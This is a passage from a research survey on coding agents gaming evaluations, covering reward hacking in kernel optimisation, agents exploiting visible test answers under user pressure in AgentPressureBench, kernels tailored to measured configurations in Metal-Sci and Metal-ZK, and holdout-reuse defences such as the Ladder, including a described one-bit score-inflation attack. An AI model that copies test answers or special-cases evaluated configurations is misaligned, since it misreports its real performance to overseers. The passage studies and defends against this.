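On KernelBench, two variants lowered the rate by 17 and 19 points, with the largest benefit for GPT-5.1-Codex. It is hard to see why 15 reviews should help so much when 10 or 20 do not help at all. Each percentage should be based on 387 runs. If those runs were independent, a 17-point drop would be too large to be due to chance, but they share the same 43 tasks and three models.

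On ALE-Bench, the rate did not fall consistently, and it rose by almost 21 points when agents reviewed every new best score. These rates are less certain because they come from only ten problems, and the reported uncertainty for Gemini 3 Pro in the basic variant is 19 points. Self-review may also be poorly suited to this kind of failure. A kernel that skips work leaves evidence in its code, whereas a route planner tuned to a few maps can look like any other.

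The same group later changed the agent more thoroughly in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). One agent repeatedly rewrote another agent's code and kept the rewrites that raised its scores on hidden data. The selection used no kernel tasks. In later tests on 38 combinations of a kernel and a model, the hacking rate was 55% for the original agent and 32% for the final one. The final agent's prompts included a reminder that a hidden test would decide the score, but Srikanth and colleagues could not tell which changes had lowered the rate.

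These rates are not comparable with the earlier 73.8% because the runs had only 20 steps and the researchers averaged three runs before applying a new rule. A kernel counted as a hack if it crashed in training, or if its isolated speedup exceeded 1.02 but less than half of that speedup remained in training. The 2% margin excludes some noise, but the rule can also be too strict. If "half" refers to the gain above 1, a kernel that becomes 1.5 times faster avoids being counted as a hack only if it originally took up at least 60% of the training time.

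### A user who keeps asking for more

Unlike the Weco AI agents, which no one urged on, agents in AgentPressureBench work with a simulated user who reports the latest public score after every round and asks for a better one. *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) introduces the benchmark, which has 34 machine-learning tasks, most of them from Kaggle competitions. Ten use tables, 12 text and 12 images. The agent has up to 30 rounds to improve a program that makes predictions. The agent's workspace contains the correct answers for the public test, but the private test stays hidden.

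Chen and colleagues ran 13 models three times on each task, for a total of 1,326 runs. They had GPT-5.4 read the code from suspicious rounds and judge whether the agent had exploited the public answers. This method can identify a shortcut even if the private score also rises, and it does not count a noisy score as cheating. On a sample that people also labelled, GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority 92% of the time, and it missed exploits more often than it reported ones that weren't there.

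The researchers counted 403 exploitative runs (30%), although their conclusion gives 462. Exploitation occurred on every task and in 12 of the 13 models. The rate was 61.0% for the GPT models and 27.3% for the Claude models. GPT models mostly copied the public answers into their predictions, while Claude models more often added them to the training data. Models that did better on the private tests also tended to exploit more, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds.

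The gap between public and private scores depends on what the program does when it does not have the answers. In a pilot study on census data, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 exploited the answers in all ten runs. Their public accuracy reached 100%, but their private accuracy averaged about 81%. In one run of the main benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.00 in public and 0.97 in private on a Russian text task, because its program still had a working method for new data. In another run, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1.00 in public and 0.00 in private on a task that involved locating characters in images of Japanese text, because its program only converted the stored answers into the required format.

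### More rounds and more pressure

Each extra round in the main experiment brings another demand, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of time from that of pressure. It does show that short tests miss much of the exploitation. Among runs that exploited the answers, the median first exploit came in round 7 for GPT and round 10 for Claude.

To isolate the effect of pressure, Chen and colleagues changed the user's tone and kept the limit at 30 rounds. For each tone, they ran four models once on each of three tasks, for a total of 12 runs.

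| User's tone | Runs with an exploit by round 5 | Average round of first exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 3 of 12 | 19.67 |
| Firm | 7 of 12 | 8.17 |
| Insistent | 9 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Abusive | 5 of 12 | 12.17 |

Pressure seems to make agents exploit the answers earlier, at least up to a point. If the runs were independent, a difference as large as that between 3 and 9 would occur by chance about 4% of the time, and one as large as that between 9 and 5 about 21% of the time. The evidence for the apparent improvement under abuse is therefore much weaker. The figures describe only timing, so they do not show whether pressure also makes more agents exploit the answers eventually. Even the friendly user asked for improvement every round, so the experiment has no condition without pressure.

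In the Weco AI study, the proxy-real gap grew between steps 10 and 100 with no user involved, so a gap can widen without social pressure. But the agents had no answers to copy, and the study's rule counted noise and overfitting, so the two studies do not show whether the number of steps or social pressure matters more.

Chen and colleagues also tested warnings on the same three tasks, with the insistent user. Without a warning, all 12 runs exploited the answers. Asking the agent to treat the answers as held-out test data reduced this to 9, and explicitly banning their use for training, tuning or prediction reduced it to 1. On the Russian text task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 first proposed the shortcut, then reread the ban and abandoned the idea. Its public score fell from 1.00 to 0.97, the same as its private score.

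Banning a specific act can work, but overfitting can result from ordinary trial and error. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), researchers told agents working on Quran recitation data that a held-out test existed and that memorising the visible examples would not help. They also removed the expected answers from the error reports. In three runs with Claude, the final error on the held-out data was still 1.6 to 2 times that on the visible data.

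## Held-out configurations in Metal-Sci and Metal-ZK

A kernel can also overfit to the sizes and settings on which the harness runs it. In August 2026 Gallego measured how often this happens by holding out one configuration per task and running the kernel on it only after the search had ended. The experiment used 22 Metal tasks on a single Apple chip, the M1 Pro.

*Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026) introduced ten of the tasks in May. They are scientific calculations, such as simulating heat flow or gravity. The other 12 form a new set, Metal-ZK, and carry out steps of modern cryptography, such as hashing. "ZK" stands for zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

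Each task has three measured configurations and one held-out configuration. For most of the scientific tasks, the held-out size lies between the measured ones. The heat simulation, for example, runs on square grids with sides of 256, 512 and 1,024 during the search and 768 afterwards. For the cryptographic tasks, the held-out configuration usually differs in more than size, for example in the modulus (the number at which the arithmetic wraps around) or the version of a hash function. In one cryptographic task, only the distribution of the data changes.

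### The search score and the held-out score

The search starts from a working kernel called the seed. In each round, a model (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5) proposes a new version, and the harness reports its correctness, running time and throughput on each measured configuration. The loop keeps the new kernel only if it beats the current best on the search score:

S(κ) = (f₁ × f₂ × f₃)^(1/3) if κ is correct on all three measured configurations, and 0 otherwise

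Here f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the kernel's throughputs on the measured configurations, each as a fraction of the most that the chip's processors and memory could sustain. The held-out score is the same fraction, f*, on the held-out configuration:

Φ(κ) = f* if κ is correct on the held-out configuration, and 0 otherwise

The harness computes Φ once, for the final kernel, and never shows it to the model. Gallego divides both scores by the seed's scores to get a measured speedup and a held-out speedup. A run counts as a win if the measured speedup is at least 1.05, and the win transfers if the held-out speedup is also at least 1.05.

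The harness passes settings such as the size or the modulus to the kernel at run time. A kernel needs these values to handle new settings, but it can also use them to recognise the measured ones.

### Sixteen wins that did not transfer

The 65 completed runs produced 53 wins, of which 37 transferred and 16 (30%) did not. The language model Claude Fable 5 read the code and logs of every failure and assigned each a cause, and Gallego reviewed the results.

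| Cause of the failure | Number of wins |
|---|---|
| Fast code for the measured configurations, neglected code for others | 9 |
| Wrong results from code that never ran during the search | 2 |
| A strategy that suited only the measured data or sizes | 3 |
| No room for improvement on the held-out configuration | 2 |

Of these 16 kernels, 12 ran at between 0.88 and 1.02 times the seed's speed, so their failure to transfer mainly meant that the gain disappeared. Two others slowed to 0.23 and 0.34 times the seed's speed, and the remaining two gave wrong results.

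Some of the small slowdowns may be measurement error. On the heat task, neither Opus 4.7 nor GPT-5.5 improved on the seed, so the final kernel was the seed itself and its held-out speedup should have been 1. In *Metal-Sci*, Gallego reports 0.86 for Opus and 0.82 for GPT-5.5. Three of the scientific failures, at 0.88, 0.94 and 0.97, are closer to 1 than either of these. Timing was steadier on three of the cryptographic tasks, where repeated measurements of the seed's search score varied by less than 1%.

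The cut-off at 1.05 also classifies similar kernels differently. One cryptographic task sorts points into buckets and adds up the points in each. The points are spread evenly across the buckets during the search, but about 38% of them fall into a single bucket in the held-out data. Gemini's kernel gave each bucket to one thread, so on the held-out data one thread did much of the work while others waited, and the speedup fell from 6.87 to 1.02. Opus's kernel also relied on an even spread, and its speedup fell from 8.36 to 1.18. Both kernels lost nearly all of their gain, but the Opus kernel counts as a transfer and the Gemini kernel as a failure.

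The two harmless cases involve no overfitting. In a simulation of sound waves, Opus made the kernel 1.26 times faster on the measured sizes, with most of the gain on the smallest grid. On the held-out grid, the seed kernel already reached 97% of the sustainable memory bandwidth, so no kernel could have been much faster.

### Three kernels with neglected paths

Sumcheck is a method for proving that someone has added up a very large table correctly. The kernel multiplies matching entries from d tables and adds up the products. In all three measured configurations, d is 2. In the fourth round, Opus added a branch for d = 2, which it called "the benchmark case". This branch uses three multiplications per pair of entries and no loop. The final kernel's measured speedup was 8.14. The held-out configuration has d = 3 and uses a different number system, so it went through the general code and ran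 at 0.90 times the seed's speed.

The held-out configuration changes two things at once, so the result alone does not show which of them mattered. When Gallego repeated the run, the new winner had no branch for d = 2, but its speedups were similar, at 5.3 on the measured configurations and 0.89 on the held-out one. This time Opus had sped up multiplication in the measured number system but not in the other one. A general improvement was possible, since GPT-5.5's kernel for the same task was 10.1 times faster on the measured configurations and 4.28 times faster on the held-out one.

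The 3D Fourier transform breaks a cube of data into waves of different frequencies. The measured cubes have sides of 32, 64 and 128 points, and the held-out cube has sides of 256. GPT-5.5 wrote a fast routine for each of the three measured lengths and used a simple direct formula for every other length. For 256 points, the seed's algorithm works in log₂ 256 = 8 stages, whereas the direct formula needs 256 multiplications for each output value, or about 32 times as much arithmetic. The kernel had a speedup of 2.95 on the measured cubes but ran at 0.23 times the seed's speed on the held-out cube.

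A kernel can fail in the same way without a branch that tests for a configuration. In a kernel for carry-less multiplication, which is binary multiplication without carrying, Opus rewrote a shared subroutine to look up partial results in a small table. In the measured configurations, the compiler inserts three copies of this subroutine into each thread's code, and the kernel runs at 2.10 times the seed's speed. The held-out configuration uses larger numbers and needs 15 copies. Their tables don't fit in the fastest memory, and the kernel slows to 0.34 times the seed's speed. Opus never mentioned the larger numbers in its reasoning over ten rounds.

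Gallego classifies this case as implicit fingerprinting. A second language model, which graded the cases without seeing the first grades, labelled it overfitting to the statistics of the measured configurations. The second label fits better, because the kernel has no code that identifies a configuration.

### Wrong answers on unmeasured paths

Both kernels that gave wrong results had large measured speedups. One task draws random samples from a d-dimensional probability distribution, where d is 8, 16 or 32 during the search. Opus wrote a specialised version for each of these values and used the version for 32 for all other values. Its measured speedup was 10.6×, but with the held-out value of 24 it processed 32 numbers where there were only 24 and returned samples with the wrong spread, without an error message. In the other case, Gemini wrote separate code for the held-out number system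 but got one constant slightly wrong. The search never ran that code, so the mistake did not affect the measured speedup of 36.5×.

GPT-5.5 avoided both errors. On the sampling task it wrote a version for d = 24 as well, along with general code for all other values. Its kernel was 18.6 times faster than the seed on the held-out configuration. Its speedup during the search was 7.19, lower than Opus's, so ranking by search score would have favoured Opus's broken kernel.

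### Removing the disclosed configurations

The three task descriptions that mistakenly disclosed the held-out configuration are all in Metal-ZK. Four winning kernels on these tasks contained code written specifically for that configuration. All four passed the final check, so they count as transfers in the 30% figure. With these four added to the failures and the two harmless cases left out, 18 of the 53 wins (34%) were tailored to the evaluation in some way.

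To test the effect of the disclosure, Gallego ran all three models again on these tasks, once with the original descriptions and once without the revealing details. With the original descriptions, four of the nine kernels had special code for the held-out configuration. Without the details, none of those four model-task pairs produced such code. The pass rate hardly changed, from seven of nine kernels with the disclosure to eight of nine without it.

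Two of the tasks didn't need the special code. The hashing task, for example, uses the same core calculation in the measured and held-out versions, so a kernel tuned for one also speeds up the other. All three failures occurred on the third task, which comes from Kyber, an encryption scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The search uses Kyber's modulus, 3,329, but the held-out configuration changes the arithmetic by using 8,380,417, the modulus of a related signature scheme.

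The table gives the held-out speedups on the Kyber task, including those from the main experiment, which used the original description.

| Model | Main experiment, disclosed | Repeat, disclosed | Repeat, redacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.21 | Wrong result | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.96 | 0.54 | 2.17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.08 | 2.31 | 0.68 |

With the disclosure, GPT-5.5 wrote a separate routine for the held-out modulus, and its kernel ran 2.31 times as fast as the seed. Without the disclosure, the model tuned its kernel to the modulus 3,329, and the kernel ran at 0.68 times the seed's speed on the held-out modulus. Gallego concludes that the disclosure had hidden a failure to generalise.

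The code supports that explanation for GPT-5.5's kernels, but the speedups are weak evidence of a general effect. The other two models did better without the disclosure. Their results also differed greatly between two runs with the same description, so a single run per condition cannot separate the effect of the disclosure from chance. The disappearance of the special code is stronger evidence, because the models had copied specific values from the descriptions and did not come up with them on their own.

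Redaction does not always prevent a model from writing code for a held-out configuration. On one of the other tasks, GPT-5.5 wrote code for the held-out hash length, 32 bytes, which the description no longer mentioned but which appears in a public standard. In this case the model had tuned its code for every length, and the kernel ran 20.8 times faster than the seed.

### Choosing configurations that models cannot guess

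The most important design rule Gallego draws from these cases is to choose a held-out configuration that a model can neither read in the task description nor guess. Only a few moduli are standard in cryptography, so a model can write a branch for each. A size chosen at random from 100,000 possibilities is much safer, and Gallego proves a version of this rule for kernels that test for particular values. Held-out sizes should also not be the usual powers of two. In two simulations, GPT-5.5 wrote code specialised for grid sizes such as 256 and 1,024, where it ran fast, and testing at the held-out sizes of 192 and 1,536 exposed this specialisation.

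An unpredictable size does not catch every kind of overfitting. The uneven data in the bucket task and the heavier workload in the multiplication task exposed weaknesses unrelated to recognising a value. A designer therefore has to choose which properties of a configuration to vary, as well as which values to use.

Predictable sizes can be very useful for finding bugs. *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (2026) compares ways of choosing test inputs for 26 kernels, ten of which contain bugs. Some bugs appear only at extreme sizes, such as a dimension of 1 or 3. Tests at these sizes found 78% of the bugs without rejecting any correct kernel. Tests with extreme values found 99% but rejected 94% of the correct kernels. An agent that guesses a test will include a dimension of 1 does little harm, because a kernel that handles this case correctly has done what the test requires.

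The held-out check should measure speed as well as correctness. Eight of the nine kernels with neglected code gave the right output on the held-out configuration but ran slower than the seed, so a correctness check alone would have passed them. The hidden tests in KernelBench-Verified check only correctness, so they could not have found these slowdowns.

Searching the code for branches that test configuration values is an extra check that takes little effort. It would flag the sumcheck and Fourier kernels, but not the multiplication kernel or the wrong constant. Gallego also recommends reporting the cause of each failure, since the 30% figure combines wrong results with gains that could not appear on the held-out configurations.

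Another of the rules, that instructions in the prompt do not help, is broader than the evidence supports. The sumcheck case shows only that a badly worded instruction can fail. The task description told models not to fix configuration values in advance, and Opus's kernel complied with this because it read d at run time before branching on it. No description told the models to make all configurations fast, and Gallego did not compare different instructions. In AgentPressureBench, a ban that named the exact shortcut stopped most agents from using it.

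### One chip and one run

The 30% rate is a rough estimate. Gallego ran each model once per task in the main experiment, usually for 10 to 15 rounds, on one chip. If the 53 wins were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 20% to 44%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the three models worked on the same tasks and each task has only one held-out configuration.

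Gallego repeated three of the Opus runs. A kernel that had transferred did so again with almost the same speedup, and the sumcheck kernel failed again. On the multiplication task, none of the ten new kernels beat the seed, so there was no speedup to transfer. The causes are also uncertain, since the two language models that graded 21 cases agreed on the exact category in 15 and on whether a case was harmless in 18.

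### New input shapes in AgentKernelArena

The loop in Gallego's experiment is simple, and the model never runs code itself. *AgentKernelArena* (Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial coding agents that compile, test and time their own kernels. The chip maker AMD released the benchmark in May 2026, with 196 tasks. In 24 of them, the agent speeds up a kernel written in HIP, AMD's GPU programming language. In another 148, it speeds up a kernel written in Triton, a higher-level language for GPU kernels. The last 24 use the same operations as the HIP tasks, but the agent gets only a PyTorch program and has to write the HIP kernel itself.

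The agents have an hour per task, can see several input shapes while they work, and are told to produce up to three versions. Afterwards, the harness runs the original program and the agent's kernel on eight new configurations, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in advance. These include very small and very large inputs, prime-number sizes, and shapes from real language models. Younesian and colleagues published the script that generates the configurations but kept the configurations secret.

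Some of the original kernels also fail on the new shapes, so the researchers report how often the agent's kernel is correct when the original is. The table gives the range across eight combinations of agent and model.

| Task | Correct on new configurations when the original is correct |
|---|---|
| HIP to HIP | 93.6–100% |
| Triton to Triton | 90.9–99.4% |
| PyTorch to HIP | 59.7–90.3% |

Kernels that started from existing code mostly kept their speed as well. For Triton, the average speedup on new shapes differed by less than 10% from the average on the visible ones, and several sets of HIP kernels did better on the new shapes. These averages exclude kernels that failed on the new shapes.

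An agent that writes a kernel from scratch has to make it handle many sizes, whereas an agent that edits an existing kernel can keep the flexibility that is usually already there. One kernel written from scratch for a feed-forward network was 9.6 times faster on the visible shapes, but had room for only 32 rows and stopped with an error when given 64. Edited kernels can have the same problem. One rewritten HIP kernel had a speedup of 28.9 but could handle at most 32 channels, and failed on an input with 37.

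Younesian and colleagues put the loss of correctness in the PyTorch tasks at up to 40%, which probably overstates the effect of new shapes because the measure does not appear to exclude kernels that never worked. The agent with the worst result, Cursor with GPT-5.4, produced correct kernels for only 69.4% of these tasks on the visible shapes, because the rest did not compile. OpenAI's Codex agent gives a cleaner comparison because all of its kernels were correct on the visible shapes. On the new shapes, 90.3% were correct.

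Younesian and colleagues believe theirs is the first systematic test of this kind for kernels written by agents. In a smaller test that Lange and colleagues ran in 2025, two simple kernels lost speed, but one for a block of an image network kept its advantage. In July 2026 Younesian and colleagues expanded AgentKernelArena to 214 tasks, but the new results, for 44 tasks, cover only the visible shapes.

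### When specialising is good engineering

Gallego and the AgentKernelArena team count a kernel that fails on other shapes as a failure, whereas Zhang and colleagues accept tuning to a known shape. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) introduces a benchmark where this tuning makes sense because its 440 shapes come from records of real AI workloads.

For a kernel that has to handle several configurations, whether specialising pays depends on how often each one occurs. Suppose that a share w of the seed's running time goes to configurations like the measured ones, where the new kernel has speedup a, and the rest goes to configurations like the held-out one, where it has speedup b. The new kernel's running time, relative to the seed's, is then

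w/a + (1 − w)/b

The new kernel is faster overall if this is below 1. Opus's sumcheck kernel (a = 8.14, b = 0.90) is faster overall once the measured kind takes up more than about 11% of the time. For GPT-5.5's Fourier kernel (a = 2.95, b = 0.23), the threshold is about 84%. Both kernels fail Gallego's rule, but the sumcheck kernel would be a good choice for many users.

Both could also have kept the seed's code for unmeasured cases, which would have avoided most of the slowdown. *CAKE* (2026) describes a system that takes a similar approach. It first tunes kernels for individual shapes, then in a separate stage combines them into one program that picks a kernel for each input and has an explicit fallback for shapes that match none of them. The developers test this program on shapes not used in tuning.

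Specialised code can work well on grid shapes it was not tuned for. The agent in *ForgeStencil* (2026) wrote separate branches for different grid shapes. Its code had an average speedup of 4.11 on the cubes the agent had tested most, and 4.04 on long slabs and thin blocks that the tuning had not targeted.

Fully general code runs slower than specialised code, though the difference can be small. For simple element-by-element operations, *Deep Learning Compilers* (2026) reports that a kernel for variable shapes ran 3.2 to 10.8% slower than kernels compiled for each shape. The variable-shape kernel needed no recompiling, which cut the total preparation time for four new shapes by about 70%. More complex kernels may slow down more.

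Models can also specialise too little. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026), models given the exact input sizes still reused the same few settings for dividing up the work. Three values accounted for up to 78% of the matrix multiplication kernels, and the poor fit made some kernels up to 1.76 times slower than necessary. A benchmark that penalised all tuning to input size would discourage a skill that these models lack.

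A task description can settle much of the dispute by stating which configurations the kernel must support and how fast it must run on them. The designer can then draw the held-out configurations from that range without revealing which ones. If a kernel rejects an input outside the range with a clear error, as the feed-forward kernel did with 64 rows, the calling program can at least switch to another kernel. Opus's sampling kernel gave no such warning.

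## One-bit feedback and the Ladder rule

Gallego scored each held-out configuration only once, after the search. A designer who also wants a hidden test to guide the agent during the search has to decide how much of each result to reveal. Organisers of machine-learning competitions faced this problem before coding agents existed, and in 2015 researchers proposed two ways to answer many questions about one hidden test set while keeping the scores close to their true values.

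### How a reused test set wears out

On the competition platform Kaggle, contestants train a model on public data and submit predictions for examples whose answers the organiser keeps secret. A public leaderboard shows each team's score on some of these examples during the contest, and the rest decide the final ranking. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, explains why the public score becomes unreliable. The score is an unbiased estimate only if the model does not depend on the secret answers. Once a team changes its model because of an earlier score, the model does depend on them, even if the team never sees them. Choosing new submissions based on earlier results from the same test is called adaptive reuse.

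Adaptive reuse can do much more damage than picking the best of many scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that requires no knowledge of the task. Suppose the public test has 4,000 yes-or-no answers and a contestant submits 400 lists of random guesses. The luckiest list will get about 52% right. The contestant can get a higher score by keeping every list that scored above 50%, roughly half of them, and taking a majority vote on each question. The vote adds up the lists' small advantages, so the combined list gets about 57% of the public answers right, but still only 50% of the answers outside the public test.

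With n test examples and k submissions, the error from this attack grows as √(k/n). If the contestant had written all k submissions before seeing any score, the error would grow only as √(log k / n). Rounding the scores hardly helps, because the attack works as long as each score is accurate to about 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points here. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places.

An analyst can also overfit a holdout set unintentionally. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues generated a training set and a holdout set of 10,000 examples each. Every example had 10,000 random measurements and a random label. A simulated analyst looked for measurements that correlated with the label in both sets and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on both sets, but 50% on fresh data. Because the analyst had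 used the holdout set to choose the measurements, the holdout score was no longer a reliable estimate of accuracy on fresh data.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to show a new score only when it clearly beats the best one so far. Their algorithm, the Ladder, works with error rates, so lower is better. The organiser chooses a margin η, such as 0.01. For each submission, the leaderboard then does the following:

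1. It measures the submission's error on the hidden test.
2. If this error is more than η below the error currently shown, it rounds the new error to the nearest multiple of η and shows that.
3. Otherwise, it shows the old number again.

The table gives a short run with η = 0.01.

| Submission | Measured error | Needed for a new score | Error shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.304 | Anything | 0.30 |
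| 2 | 0.296 | Below 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.287 | Below 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.283 | Below 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.331 | Below 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 0.276 | Below 0.28 | 0.28 |

Submission 4 is slightly better than any before it and submission 5 is much worse, but the contestant sees the same score for both. This defeats the voting attack, because the contestant can no longer tell which random lists did slightly better than chance. The contestant can identify a better list only when it improves the reported score, and each improvement makes the next one less likely.

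The Ladder also doesn't report a small real improvement, but a contestant who keeps building on submission 4 will see a new score once the gains add up to more than the margin. The kernel loop in *AutoKernel* has a similar rule, keeping only changes that gain more than 1%, but its agent sees every timing, so the rule doesn't limit what the agent learns the way the Ladder does.

The guarantee holds because the reported score can change only a limited number of times. With errors between 0 and 1 and a margin of 0.01, it can change only about 100 times, no matter how many submissions there are. A smaller margin makes the scores more precise but allows more changes, which leak more information. Ignoring logarithms, a margin of η gives a rounding error of about η and an error from leaked information of about √(1/(ηn)). The two are equal when η = n^(−1/3), and Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's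 total error is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

A tenfold reduction in error therefore takes about 1,000 times as many test examples. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) reduces this to about 316 times with a randomised version of the Ladder, whose error shrinks as 1/n^0.4 for n test examples. No method can achieve an error that shrinks faster than √(log k / n) for k submissions, so a tenfold reduction takes at least 100 times as many examples. The Ladder guarantees accuracy only for the best score so far. Accurate scores for every submission are probably infeasible in long contests because, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no efficient method can provide them for many more than n² adaptive submissions.

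Contestants can weaken the protection by opening several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Agents that share their results weaken the protection in the same way, so a harness should keep one record for the whole group.

Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the margin from the data, so η doesn't have to be chosen in advance. It compares the new submission with the best so far, example by example, and requires an improvement of more than s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences. With 3,600 examples, the required improvement is about 0.24 percentage points if the two models disagree on 2% of the examples, and about 0.75 if they disagree on 20%.

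Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest about photo quality through this version. The rankings hardly changed, with only a few teams in the top ten moving by a place or two. The contest had little overfitting, so the replay shows only that the Ladder would have lost little accuracy. It also cannot show how the contestants would have worked with less feedback.

### The reusable holdout

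Thresholdout, an algorithm by Dwork and colleagues, instead reveals a model's score on the holdout set only when its score on the training set is misleading. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, it returns the training score, which the analyst already knows. Otherwise it returns the holdout score with random noise added and uses up one unit of a fixed budget. When the budget is gone, it returns no more scores.

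Suppose a model scores 81% on the training set and 79% on the holdout set. Thresholdout returns 81%, and the analyst learns only that the two scores roughly agree. If the scores are 90% and 80%, it returns something like 80.4%, which shows that the model has overfitted.

Thresholdout also adds noise to the threshold. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without revealing much about any one person in the data. Here it limits how much the analyst can learn about any one holdout example. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of overfitted models grows more slowly than the square of that size.

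In the random-label experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result. When Dwork and colleagues gave 20 of the measurements a real connection to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. They used weaker settings than their proof requires, so the proof does not guarantee these results.

A coding benchmark could treat its visible tests as the training set and confirm the visible score unless it disagreed with the score on a large hidden set. The agent would find out about overfitting while it could still fix it, but each warning would use up some of the budget. Hardt considers the Ladder more accurate for ranking contestants.

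### Counting the programs that feedback can produce

Gallego applies the same kind of reasoning to a search for programs, asking how far a program's measured score can exceed its true score. Suppose the harness draws N test configurations at random and scores every program on them. A program's measured score is its average on those N configurations, and its true score is its average over all the configurations the harness could have drawn. All scores lie within a range of width B, which is 1 if they run from 0 to 1.

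A harness that answers only "better" or "not better" gives the agent one bit of feedback per round. If the agent's random choices are fixed, its first program is always the same, because it has had no feedback yet. There are two possible second programs, one for each answer, and four possible third programs. Over ten rounds, the agent could submit 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 different programs, or 1,024 counting the starting program. With k bits of feedback, there are at most 2^(k+1) programs, including the starting one. A real run follows only one path through the tree of possible programs, but the whole tree is fixed before the harness draws any tests.

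Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading an average of independent draws can be. For one program chosen before the draw,

P(measured score − true score > r) ≤ exp(−2Nr²/B²)

By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities. The probability that any program in the tree scores more than r too high is therefore at most

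2^(k+1) · exp(−2Nr²/B²)

Setting this equal to a chosen failure probability β and solving for r gives

r = B · √(((k + 1) · ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N))

With probability at least 1 − β, no program the agent submits scores more than r above its true score, even if the agent tries to cheat. Gallego checked the argument with the proof assistant Lean, taking Hoeffding's inequality as given.

The table works this out for ten rounds and β = 0.05. The top row applies Hoeffding's inequality to a single program.

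| Feedback | Bits leaked | r with 3 configurations | Configurations needed for r = 0.1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, one program written in advance | 0 | 0.71B | About 150 |
| One bit a round | 10 | 1.33B | About 530 |
| Full numerical feedback | 1,920 | 14.9B | About 67,000 |

An error bound r larger than the score range B is uninformative, because no score can be wrong by more than the whole range. This is the case with three configurations, even at one bit of feedback per round. Three configurations would be a weak test even for a program that had received no feedback.

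The 1,920 bits come from sending one 64-bit number for each of three configurations in each of ten rounds. The 67,000 configurations are enough only if the harness still sends at most 192 bits a round. If it reported a separate number for every configuration, k would grow in proportion to N, and r would stay near 14.9B however many configurations the designer added. A larger test set therefore helps only if the harness combines the results before reporting them.

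The Metal suites do not meet the bound's assumptions, because their configurations are fixed rather than drawn at random and their search score is not an ordinary average. The calculation roughly indicates the scale a guarantee would require, but it does not support definite conclusions about any particular kernel.

### An attack with one bit a round

A better proof could not make r much smaller in general, because Gallego describes an attack that inflates the score at the same rate, up to a constant factor. The attack assumes that a program can recognise a configuration's group and run faster or slower accordingly, as kernels in the Metal suites can.

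Suppose test sizes fall into 12 equally likely groups and the harness has drawn 48 sizes. Each group has four tests on average, but some have more by chance. The attacker submits a program that is fast on group A and slow on group B. If this program beats a neutral reference program, group A has more tests. Six comparisons cover all 12 groups. The final program is fast on whichever group in each pair has more tests and slow on the other.

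Its true score is the same as the reference program's, because it is fast on six equally likely groups and slow on the other six. Its measured score is higher by at least (σ/8)·√(m/N) on average, where m is the number of groups and σ is how much each group's score goes up or down. With the largest possible σ, the gap is at least 3 points on a scale of 100. In Gallego's simulation, the six bits raised the score by about 14 points.

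The advice to choose held-out sizes at random from a very large range only partly protects against this attack. Random selection makes branches for individual sizes nearly useless, but a program can still divide the range into equally likely intervals and branch on those. In a simulation with 25,600 possible values, branching on intervals inflated the score about 47 times as much as branching on single values.

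### One bit against full scores

The bound and the attack describe the worst case, and a loose bound does not prove that overfitting occurred. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, despite repeated submissions. Blum and Hardt had suggested one possible reason, which is that contestants who only check whether they have clearly beaten their own best score are in effect already using the Ladder.

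In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested a related explanation with AI agents. They suspected that good machine-learning strategies are mostly short lists of familiar choices, which leave little room for details of the test. Agents based on Claude Opus worked on eight datasets, for tasks such as predicting income from census data, classifying images and modelling language. Each agent repeatedly edited a training script, trained a model and had the model scored on a validation set that the agent could not open. The researchers then measured the models on a separate holdout set.

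Some agents received the numerical validation score, while others learned only whether the new model had beaten the best so far. This one-bit rule is stricter than the original Ladder because it never shows a number, but looser because it has no margin, so any improvement counts. On all eight datasets, the one-bit agents matched or slightly beat the others on the holdout set. With three runs per condition, the slight advantage could easily be chance, but withholding the scores did no visible harm. Bertran and colleagues suggest that agents mostly choose between quite different strategies, whose effects are large enough to show up in a yes-or-no answer.

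One-bit feedback also made it possible to calculate useful error margins. Each agent could make at most 50 submissions and 7 improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the other six can be spread over the remaining 49 submissions in about 14 million ways. Specifying one of these takes about 24 bits, rather than one for each of the 50 submissions. With 5,000 validation examples, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound then give a margin of 4.7 percentage points for the last improvement. With a sharper inequality for accuracy scores, the margins on the five classification datasets were between 0.6 and 2.5 points. The actual differences between validation and holdout accuracy were at most 1.9 points.

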